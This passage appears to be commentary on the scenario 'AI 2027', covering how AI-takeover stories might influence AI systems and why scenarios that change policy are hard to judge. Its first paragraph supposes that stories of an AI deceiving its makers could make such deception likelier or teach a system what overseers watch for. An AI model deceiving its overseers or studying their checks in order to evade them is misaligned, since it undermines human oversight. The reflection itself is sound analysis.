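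AI systems may be among the readers too. They learn from enormous amounts of text, and *AI 2027* mentions that themes from science fiction seem to influence how real systems behave. A story about an AI that deceives its makers might therefore make such deception slightly more likely, or teach a system what its overseers will look for. *AI 2027* does not measure this effect, and one more story may add little to the many that already exist.

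If a scenario changes what people do, its accuracy becomes harder to judge. Suppose a government reads about Agent-4 and restricts AI research in 2027, and no disaster follows. Supporters will say that the warning worked, while critics will say that there was never any danger. The AI Futures Project has made its forecasts easier to interpret by stating that they now apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A deliberate slowdown would not prove such a forecast wrong, but nobody could then find out whether it had been right.
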